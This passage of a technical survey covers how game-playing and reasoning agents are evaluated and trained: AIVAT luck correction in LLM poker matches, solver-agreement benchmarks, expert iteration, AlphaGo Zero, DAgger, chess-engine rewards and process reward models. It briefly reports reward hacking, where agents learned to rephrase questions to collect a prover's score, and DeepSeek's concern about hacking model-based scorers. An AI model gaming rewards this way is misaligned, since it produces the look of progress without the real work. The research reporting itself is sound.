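Much of the precision came from knowing the probabilities of Pluribus's own actions. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, reanalysed the match without those probabilities, correcting only for the cards. The standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5 with one reference learned from the hands, and rose to 9.9 with another that had less data to learn from. People cannot state the probabilities of their own actions, so Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman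 AI for multiplayer poker*, say they could not meaningfully apply AIVAT to individual professionals.

Language models don't usually supply probabilities, but AIVAT works if the evaluator knows only one side's strategy. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a strong poker program, and used the program's probabilities to correct the results for luck. Two of the models beat the program on uncorrected chip totals.

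| Model | Raw result, bb/100 | Corrected result, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |

Correcting for luck lowers GPT-5.4's result from +29.1 to −17.8. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces it to +5.5, and subtracting the effects of favourable cards (9.6) and favourable choices by the program (13.8) accounts for the rest. The corrected result is almost five standard errors below zero, so GPT-5.4 was clearly the weaker player. However, the corrected results of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank these models with any confidence.

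The same opponent and correction can also measure improvements to an agent. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models a library of advice written by poker experts, and a program selected the passages relevant to each decision. GPT-5.5's corrected loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 bb/100, with stated margins of about 2 on each figure. Without the correction, detecting a difference of this size would take a very long match.

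### Stopping a match early

A less noisy result should let an evaluator stop sooner, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data. If the evaluator checks it repeatedly and stops at the first favourable reading, each check is another chance to get one by luck. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated this on a leaderboard and got false positives in 61% of cases where there was no real effect.

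They therefore combined AIVAT with confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results. They tested this on 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54. With a confidence sequence that is only approximately valid in a finite match, reaching a precision of ±1 big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands with raw results as with corrected ones. With a stricter sequence, which is exact for a match of any length, it took only 1.37 times as many.

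The stricter method gains so little because it has to allow for the most extreme result possible. If B is the largest amount a hand can win or lose, and α is the permitted rate of error, the interval after t hands extends at least this far on each side:

```
4 × B × ln(2/α) / t
```

With 200 big blinds at stake and α at 0.05, the method needs about 2,950 hands to reach a precision of ±1 big blind, even if almost no variance remains.

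Both figures have caveats. On corrected results, the approximate method gave false positives 12.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The 1.37 figure assumes that corrected results, like raw ones, never exceed 200 big blinds, which Li and colleagues did not prove for this game. The target precision of ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 bb/100, is also too coarse to show that an agent that folds every hand is losing. For finer comparisons, the 54-fold reduction in variance is a better guide to how many fewer hands are needed, because that number is roughly proportional to the variance.

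### Choosing the values after seeing the hands

AIVAT's guarantee holds for any reference values, as long as the evaluator doesn't choose them based on the results of the hands being scored. In the all-in example, suppose the evaluator values the win at 0 and the loss at +500, which average +100 when weighted by their probabilities. A win then becomes 100 + 100 − 0 = 200, and a loss becomes −100 + 100 − 500 = −500. The mean is still 60. But an evaluator who picks these values only after seeing the player win records the +200 and never records the −500 that would balance it.

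Kim and Sandholm did this systematically with the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match. They first tuned the values to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, a goal that earlier researchers had proposed for learning a reference. All 14 players, Pluribus included, then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain in poker is another's loss. They next tuned the values separately for each player, once to make the player seem to win and once to make them seem to lose. They succeeded in all 28 cases, with p-values below 10⁻⁶³.

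The rule is therefore to fix the reference's values before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published match that broke it. Li and colleagues prove that a slightly looser rule is enough, under which the evaluator may keep improving the reference during a match as long as the values for each hand depend only on earlier hands. Others can check this if the evaluator records when each set of values was made.

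### Agreement with a solver

A reference can also grade poker decisions directly. The usual reference is a solver, a program that computes a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate positions.

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta et al., 2025) scores language models on how often they choose the solver's action in 11,000 poker situations. GPT-4 chose it 65.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 80.6% after training on the solver's choices. This kind of test doesn't require long matches, and higher scores went with better play among versions of the same model. Over 50,000 hands, the version that scored 80.6% beat one that scored 69.6% by 24.8 bb/100 and one that scored 61.3% by 50.9 bb/100.

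When the reference grades decisions directly, however, its errors count against the agent. Suppose a player can either fold and lose nothing or make the same 100-chip bet with a 45% chance of winning. The bet loses 10 chips on average. The reference that values a win at +80 and a loss at −50 puts the bet at 0.45 × 80 − 0.55 × 50 = +8.5, so it marks the correct fold as a mistake every time. If the same reference is used to correct results instead, a win counts as +28.5 and a loss as −41.5, so the bet still averages −10.

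Grading against an accurate solver causes difficulties too. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, point out that games with hidden information do not in general have an objectively best move. At equilibrium, a player may need to bet a hand 60% of the time and check it 40%, and the two actions then have the same expected value. Zhuang and colleagues kept situations where the solver chose one action more than half the time, and counted that action as the correct answer. In this example, their method would give 60% to an agent that followed the solver's strategy exactly and 100% to one that always bet, even though an opponent could learn to exploit the agent that always bet.

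Zhuang and colleagues also had their trained Llama model play GPT-4, which won by 22.2 bb/100 despite its lower agreement with the solver. That result could easily be luck, because with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over the match's 1,000 hands is about 41 bb/100. In the record of play, however, Llama shows a specific weakness against "donk bets", which are bets into the player who led the betting before the shared cards appeared. GPT-4 made a donk bet in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and won all 15. Solvers rarely bet this way, and the training situations assumed that both players followed the solver, so Llama had little practice in responding.

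Equilibrium play protects a player against every opponent, but it isn't the best reply to a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. Brown and Sandholm note that this only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while paper wins every time. Because the player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium, a match against a solver cannot expose predictable play, even with all the luck removed. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their benchmark and suspect that the models they tested would lose much more to an opponent who adapted to them.

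Their results also show how far an equilibrium strategy can fall short of the most that could be won from a weak opponent. One of their test agents folded whenever it could, and GTO Wizard AI won 64.6 bb/100 from it. An opponent who raised every hand would alternate between winning half a big blind and a whole one, for an average of 75 bb/100. No strategy could win more, yet a test of agreement with the solver would mark many of those raises as mistakes.

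## Training an agent on the results of search

Stockfish and the poker solvers existed before the agents they graded. An agent can also supply its own reference, because a network plays better with a long search than without one. Developers can therefore train the network to choose, without searching, the move that the search would pick. They then use the improved network in the search and repeat the process.

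### How search improves a policy

The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position and builds a tree of the positions they reach. Each simulation follows moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value and passes the estimate back to every move on the path. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had each simulation pick the move with the highest score:

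```
score(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c × √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) ) + w × π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)
```

Here n counts simulations and r adds up the results of those that went through move a. The first term is the move's average result, the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the third favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. Anthony and colleagues set w to 100. If the network gives an untried move a probability of 0.3, the move starts with a bonus of 30, which falls to 0.30 after 100 simulations and 0.03 after 1,000. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highest, then depends increasingly on the simulated results.

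When the search ends, the share of simulations that went through each move forms a new policy, which the network is trained to imitate. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the search finds a strong reply to the first move, it may run only 1,500 of its 10,000 simulations through that move, with 8,000 through the second and 500 through the third. The new policy is then 15%, 80% and 5%.

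Anthony and colleagues called their training loop expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. Each round has four steps.

1. The network plays games against itself, and the program keeps one position from each game.
2. The search examines each of these positions.
3. The network trains to match the search's choices.
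4. The improved network goes back into the search, which makes the next round's reference stronger.

For the third step, they compared two training targets. One was the single move that the search chose, and the other was the full set of simulation shares:

```
loss = − Σ_a [ n(s, a) / n(s) ] × log π(a|s)
```

If two moves receive 5,000 and 4,900 simulations, the single-move target gives the second no more weight than a blunder, while the target based on shares of simulations gives the two nearly equal weight. Networks trained on the two targets failed to predict the search's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions. But the network trained on shares was stronger by 50 Elo points (±13), which suggests that its mistakes were less serious.

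After further training on positions from its own play, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, using a single evaluation per move where the search used 10,000 simulations. When Anthony and colleagues put the network into the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original search. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but it helped far more than doubling the number of simulations in the original search, which gave a win rate of only 56%.

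They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that learns from game results alone. REINFORCE makes every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely, so it discourages good moves in lost games until many games average out the luck. Expert iteration produced stronger policies faster, and its results varied little across five training runs. The comparison measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on random playouts inside the search, so it somewhat favors expert iteration.

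Game results still affect training, because many of the simulations in Hex play random moves until one side has won. Anthony and colleagues later added a second output to the network that estimates the chance of winning, and trained it on the results of games that the network finished by itself. Games finished by the full search would have made a better target, but they required too much computation. Using games finished by the network also has an advantage, because the resulting estimates, unlike Stockfish's, reflect how well this agent can play on from a position.

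Adding the value estimate substantially improved both the search and the network. The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. The games were played on a small 9 × 9 board, and a newer version of MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger, was not available for testing.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

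Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, independently developed the same loop for Go. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, with no human games. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, explains that a single network replaced the separate policy and value networks of earlier versions. For each position, the network produces move probabilities p and a value v, and training minimizes

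```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_search(a) × log p(a) + a penalty on large weights
```

The number z is the real result of the game, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The policy π_search comes from each move's share of the simulations, as in expert iteration.

The term that trains the moves does not use the result of the game. If a player makes 100 good moves and then loses through one blunder, the agent is still trained to imitate the good moves. The value term does use the result, which is a very noisy label for a single position. But predicting the average result minimizes the average squared error, so a kind of position that leads to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40% of the time gets a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

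This division suits the two signals because the search can compare moves in a position before the game ends, while the results of millions of finished games correct the values that the search relies on. This correction matters more in AlphaGo Zero than in the Hex program, because AlphaGo Zero's search has no random playouts and depends on the network's value for every unfinished position.

Training on game results corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. If the network overrates a formation, the search steers games into it, the program loses more of them than the network predicted, and training lowers its estimate. The search avoids formations the network underrates, so few games test those estimates. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. Even so, the program plays only copies of itself,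 and later Go programs trained this way still had serious blind spots.

In a second check that also used real outcomes, a new network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match between them. Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, dropped the test and updated a single network continuously. It still trained its move predictions on search results and its value predictions on game results. Because chess has draws, the value predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning.

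To compare self-play with human examples, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on moves from strong players' games on an online Go server. This network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Copying human moves more accurately only brings a network closer to human play, while in self-play the target improves along with the network. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

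At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's search was still a much stronger player than the network it had trained. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network chose moves without looking ahead.

### Learning from an expert in the agent's own situations

In both programs, the training positions came from the learner's own games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows why this is important whenever an agent learns from an expert. The simplest kind of imitation trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation recorded while the expert worked. But once the agent makes a mistake, it may enter a situation the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing useful and is likely to make another mistake.

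Suppose an agent errs in 1% of the situations that the expert visits, and after its first error it gets every later step wrong. Over 50 steps it makes an average of 10.9 wrong choices, and over 100 steps it makes 37.2. If it could recover at once from each error, the averages would be 0.5 and 1. Ross and colleagues give bounds for both cases. If each step costs between 0 and 1, ε is the agent's error rate and T is the number of steps, then

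```
Error rate measured in the expert's situations:      cost(agent) ≤ cost(expert) + T² × ε
Error rate measured in the agent's own situations:   cost(agent) ≤ cost(expert) + u × T × ε
```

The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is the largest possible decision loss, with the expert as the reference. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

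Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for a low error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. The agent acts, the expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken, and the agent trains on all the labels collected so far before acting again. Expert iteration extends this method by improving the expert between rounds.

In one experiment, a person demonstrated steering in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space. Adding more laps of demonstration did not help the ordinary imitator, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In another experiment, an agent learned to play Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the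 expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger agents also got stuck in early rounds, but they learned to escape from the expert's labels for those situations.

DAgger still treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near a cliff. If the agent drives over the edge, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is easy to imitate. An agent that minimizes its disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

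Their alternative, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"), uses the expert's values instead of its moves. The agent performs the task up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action there. The expert then finishes the task, and the program records the total cost from that step on. Many repetitions give estimates of the expert's Q-values in situations that the agent reaches, and the agent learns to choose actions with a low cost. Driving off the cliff has a very high cost under this method, even if the expert's next move would be easy to predict.

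The values still assume that the expert finishes the task. Suppose a driver can take a narrow road between two cliffs or a longer, safe road, and the expert needs 10 minutes for the narrow road and 15 for the long one. AggreVaTe then trains the agent to take the narrow road, even if the agent always falls off it and could have driven the long road in 18 minutes. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that their method has this limit when the expert is much better than any policy the agent can learn. The same problem arises when an engine recommends a sacrifice that the agent cannot follow up.

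An older method, SEARN, has the agent itself finish the task after the trial action, which measures what the agent can achieve. This can be impractical when the agent is still bad at the task, for instance when driving a real car. Researchers who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's values.

### Training on chess engine scores

In chess, developers can skip the loop and train the agent directly on the evaluations of an engine that is already much stronger. In the largest such effort, *Amortized planning with large-scale transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 15 billion position-and-move pairs scored by Stockfish. The network predicts the chance of winning after a given move, so it can choose a move by comparing these predictions, without search. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) gives the network's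 Elo rating as 2299 and its accuracy on chess puzzles as 95.4%.

Hwang and colleagues used this network as the reference for training three general language models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The training set had 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, which have one clearly best line of play. One version of the experiment gave a model a reward of 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The other used the network's estimated winning chance after the model's move as the reward, so a decent second choice might earn 0.67. The models never played a game during training, so the experiment compared two ways of using a reference and did not test either against a reward based on game results.

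The graded reward usually did better, and two of the three models learned almost nothing with the single-move reward. The training algorithm probably explains part of the difference. For each position, the model gives eight answers, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model finds the best move 2% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 85% of positions, so they all score 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. With the graded reward, eight wrong answers usually still get different scores, so the algorithm can reinforce the better ones.

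All the models stopped improving at or below 25 to 30% of puzzles solved, far behind the network that graded them, so the quality of the reference was not what limited them. Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models' weak knowledge of chess. Before training, none of the models could correctly write out a position after a sequence of one to five moves, and the versions tuned to follow instructions did little better than chance at choosing between two candidate moves. Training on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning did not raise the plateau. The runs lasted only 150 training steps, so the effect of much longer training is unknown.

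In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) got further with Qwen3-8B by teaching it more chess first. They trained it on conversations about chess and then on over 21,000 answers from stronger models, keeping only answers that chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. They then used reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions, giving most of the reward for choosing a top-three move and the rest for legal moves and correct formatting. On test positions, the original model chose a top-three move 13.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a random player. Its share rose to 23.4% after the training on conversations and answers, and to 40.2% after reinforcement learning.

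They scored single moves instead of whole games because Stockfish had searched 20 plies ahead, so its evaluation of each move already accounted for strong play afterwards. Scoring single moves saves a lot of computation.

Liu and colleagues also tried a graded reward based on a move's rank among all legal moves, and the model fell from the same initial 23.4% to 12.7%. It trained on only 10,000 positions, but less data alone would not explain a result below the starting point. Rank also doesn't measure how much worse one move is than another. With 30 legal moves, the step from first to second place changes the reward by about 0.03, whether the second move is almost as good or loses the queen. But Hwang and colleagues found that a rank reward ended up working about as well as one based on winning chances, so the form of the reward may not be the whole explanation.

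In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wen and colleagues used written explanations to address the lack of chess knowledge. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle along with Stockfish's solution and asked it to write out the reasoning as if it were discovering the answer. They trained C1, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 39,000 of these explanations. They then trained it further on new puzzles, rewarding it only for matching Stockfish's best move.

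C1 found the right first move in 48.1% of test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and used an average of 178 tokens per answer instead of 6,418. Gemini had access to Stockfish's solutions when it wrote the explanations, but not during the test. The real reference was therefore Stockfish, and C1 remained far below it, though Tang and colleagues describe the result as a student surpassing its teacher.

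Tang and colleagues also tested partial credit for moves that started from or ended on the correct square. The table shows their results next to those of Liu and colleagues. The first two rows give the share of top-three moves, and the last two give the share of puzzles with a correct first move, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

| Model | Main reward in reinforcement learning | Before | After |
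|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One of Stockfish's top three moves | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rank among the legal moves | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| C1 | Stockfish's best move only | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| C1 | Best move, with half credit for a correct square | 40.9% | 39.3% |

Partial credit for choosing the right piece can reward bad moves, because moving a rook to the wrong square may lose the game even if the rook was the right piece to move. Grading helped in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where the grades were estimates of the expected result. The single-move reward worked for C1 because the explanations had already enabled it to find the best move fairly often.

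### Learning the labels or learning to play

High puzzle scores do not prove that a model has learned to play chess. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Ethan Tang, who was not involved in C1, trained a much smaller model, KinGPT, only on positions and best moves. KinGPT has 25 million parameters and writes no reasoning. On the 20 puzzle types used in the C1 study, it found the right first move 70.3% of the time, while C1 had scored 53.6%.

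Ethan Tang's comparison supports the conclusion that a model can score well on these puzzles without explicit reasoning. It does not support his broader conclusion that pattern-matching explains most of the success of chess-trained language models. KinGPT trained on over 13 million puzzle positions, more than 150 times as many as C1, and the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles. C1 scored lower, but it may have relied on something other than pattern-matching. Its explanations are poor evidence of how it chose its moves, since the reward checked only the final move.

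Another version of KinGPT was trained on positions from complete games between Stockfish and weakened copies of itself. On checkmate puzzles, it found a correct move in only 2.2% of positions, compared with 81.7% for the version trained on puzzles. The game-trained version may not have had enough data to learn the rules, since it often failed to produce a legal move and had only 54,681 training positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzle-trained version. The result therefore doesn't establish that best-move labels from one kind of position are useless in another.

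Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, ran a cleaner test on tic-tac-toe, where a program can work out the best moves in every position, so the labels were perfect and covered the whole game. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to choose a best move. Their strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 73% accuracy when the prompt described the board in words, but only 44% when it showed the same board as a text drawing. When they rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some of those changes may be harmless, because a position can have several best moves. The drop from 73% to 44% is a clearer failure, because the positions and their best moves were the same. The models had learned choices that depended on how the prompt presented the board, which a better reference could not have fixed.

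Whole games test whether a model can apply what it has learned to positions that its own moves create. In ChessArena's tournament, Liu and colleagues' trained model was rated 1776, compared with 1335 for the original Qwen3-8B and 1524 for a player that moved at random. The trained model's rating is based on only 16 games, with a 95% interval from 1593 to 1959, but the improvement over the original is clear, so training on single moves did help in complete games. The model still depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt. Without the list, its share of top-three moves fell from 40.2% to 20.2%.

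Reinforcement learning for both this model and C1 used positions from Lichess rather than from the models' own games, so they had little chance to learn how to recover from their own typical mistakes. A remedy based on DAgger would be to let the model play, have Stockfish score the moves available in each position it reaches, and train on those scores.

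## Process reward models compared with outcome rewards

Stockfish can score any chess move because the rules of chess let it search ahead. No such engine exists for a line of algebra or a click on a shopping site, so developers use a language model as the scorer. A process reward model (PRM) reads a task and the steps so far and scores each step, usually with a probability. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a complete solution once, estimating the chance that the final answer is right.

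Process reward models (PRMs) and outcome reward models can both pick the best of many finished solutions or supply rewards in training. A PRM can also guide a search because it scores unfinished solutions. To rank finished solutions, a developer has to combine the PRM's step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies them. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct then score 0.82, but if one of the ten has only a 30% chance, the score falls to 0.25. Multiplying also favours short solutions, since thirty steps at 98% score only 0.55.

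### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to train a PRM is to have people label the steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but poor suggestion. Because this work was expensive, the researchers favoured solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

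Rollouts make human labels unnecessary. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) is a well-known dataset built this way. The labels are noisy: with eight continuations from a point where the true chance of success is 50%, the typical error is 18 percentage points. Reliably showing that a step raised the chance from 50% to 60% takes about 385 continuations from before the step and 385 from after it. A ten-step solution would need more than 4,000 in total, since the continuations after one step also serve as those before the next.

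A stronger model can also judge the steps directly or label them to train a smaller PRM. This costs less than human labels, but the PRM can learn the stronger model's mistakes.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which the researchers counted as step feedback. Another learned from final answers alone, using expert iteration with a very simple search. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the process.

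Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem and submitted one, chosen by majority vote or with a reward model. The study measured the share of final answers that were wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, the share with at least one faulty step.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
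| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same number of right answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached them by faulty reasoning. One of its solutions included the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see a fault.

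The last two rows give the cleanest comparison of the reward models, because both models chose among solutions from the same model. The PRM, trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions, was barely better than the ORM. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM had largely learned to check steps, even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warned that the finding might not hold outside mathematics, where faulty steps may lead to good results more often.

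Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one for 78.2% of them. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels.

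A second experiment did, with the large PRM in place of the human labellers. It graded solutions from a small model that had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Lightman and colleagues then trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's score for each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution
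- an automatic check of the final answer

Each small reward model was scored on how often it picked a solution with the right final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large PRM's verdicts gave better results than the automatic check. A stronger reference was thus a better source of labels than the real outcome, even though the test counted only outcomes. The automatic check probably did worse because it also approves solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which trains the reward model to approve that reasoning.

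The experiment did not use these scores to train a model to write better solutions, so it did not test the risk that a model would learn what the reference wrongly approves.

### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without being useful, as when a solver restates the question. A wrong step can also do little harm if the solver notices the mistake and recovers. Human labellers mostly judge whether a step is correct, while rollouts estimate the chance of success after it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that training and search should instead use how much the step changes the chance of success, which they call progress. They reported that earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%.

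The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover, and a step's progress is its advantage under the prover. They score each step with

```
Q_agent(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)
```

where α sets the weight of progress. The agent's own Q-value keeps the real outcome in the score.

If the prover is the agent itself, the second term adds nothing to training, because ordinary reinforcement learning already reinforces steps with a high advantage for the agent. A very strong prover doesn't help much either, because it can solve the problem after either a good or a bad step. One way to build provers of different strengths is to vary K, the number of attempts the agent gets, and count a success if any attempt works. If the agent's chance of success after a step is q, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K.

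Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another.

| Attempts (K) | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The two steps are easier to tell apart with four attempts than with one, but with 32 the difference almost disappears, and the noise in rollout labels would hide it. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used these provers to guide a search by Google's open Gemma language models. Four attempts worked better than two or 32.

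The best prover was sometimes weaker than the agent. In search, Gemma 27B gained more from a 9B prover than from a copy of itself. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover worked best for both 2B and 9B agents. According to the theorem behind these results, a good prover's advantages should differ clearly between the steps the agent is likely to take, and should not rank those steps very differently from the agent's own advantages.

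The second condition addresses a problem also seen in chess, where an engine recommends a sacrifice that the agent cannot follow up. A prover about as strong as the agent is less likely to reward a step that only a much stronger solver could use.

In reinforcement learning, progress scores produced accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Agents trained with them also solved problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. This is partly because an outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, while a progress score can still reinforce the good steps.

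The form of the score also affects whether an agent can exploit it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's Q-value instead of its advantage, the agents learned only to rephrase the question. If the prover can solve a problem 95% of the time, it can still do so after a restatement, so the agent earns 0.95 without risking a mistake. The advantage of that step is zero because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success.

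### What outcome labels can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome labels are not fundamentally harder to learn from than step labels. Their method takes recorded episodes that have only a total reward. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, chosen so that the step rewards in each episode add up to the total as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use this function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated result is at most a constant times

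```
H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )
```

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of episodes and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. For a fixed error, n must grow with the cube of H, so twice as many steps may require eight times as many episodes. The claim that the two kinds of label are equally hard to learn from holds only up to factors of this size.

C measures how well the recorded episodes cover what the new policy does. For each action in each situation, we divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the old policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. C can be far smaller than the same ratio for whole episodes. If an old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, it produced any particular sequence of actions about once in a million episodes. But if earlier choices do not affect later situations, the old policy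 took each action half the time, so C is only 2.

For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so the last step identifies the entire sequence and C is again a million. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee may require more episodes than anyone could collect. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the computer can find the candidate that fits best.

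The step labels in the theorem are the parts of the final reward that the agent earns at each step, not a stronger reference's judgments of those steps. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, so these labels would be zero for every move but the last and would add no information to the result. Stockfish's score for a move contains much more information because it summarizes millions of continuations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that outcomes are as informative as a good engine's scores.

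Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, while Q-values can lead to a worse one. The result for advantages follows from the performance difference lemma. The reference's expected result is fixed, so an agent that maximizes the sum of the reference's advantages also maximizes its own result, however weak the reference is.

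The proof applies to exact advantages and the policy that training would eventually reach, so it is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that the choice of prover makes a large difference. When advantages are estimated from a limited number of rollouts, the agent learns very little from a prover whose advantages are almost all near zero.

### Objections to step scores in training

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with reinforcement learning on automatic checks of final answers. In its report, DeepSeek listed PRMs among the methods that had not worked. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. It also expected a model-based scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to prevent this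 would complicate training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search.

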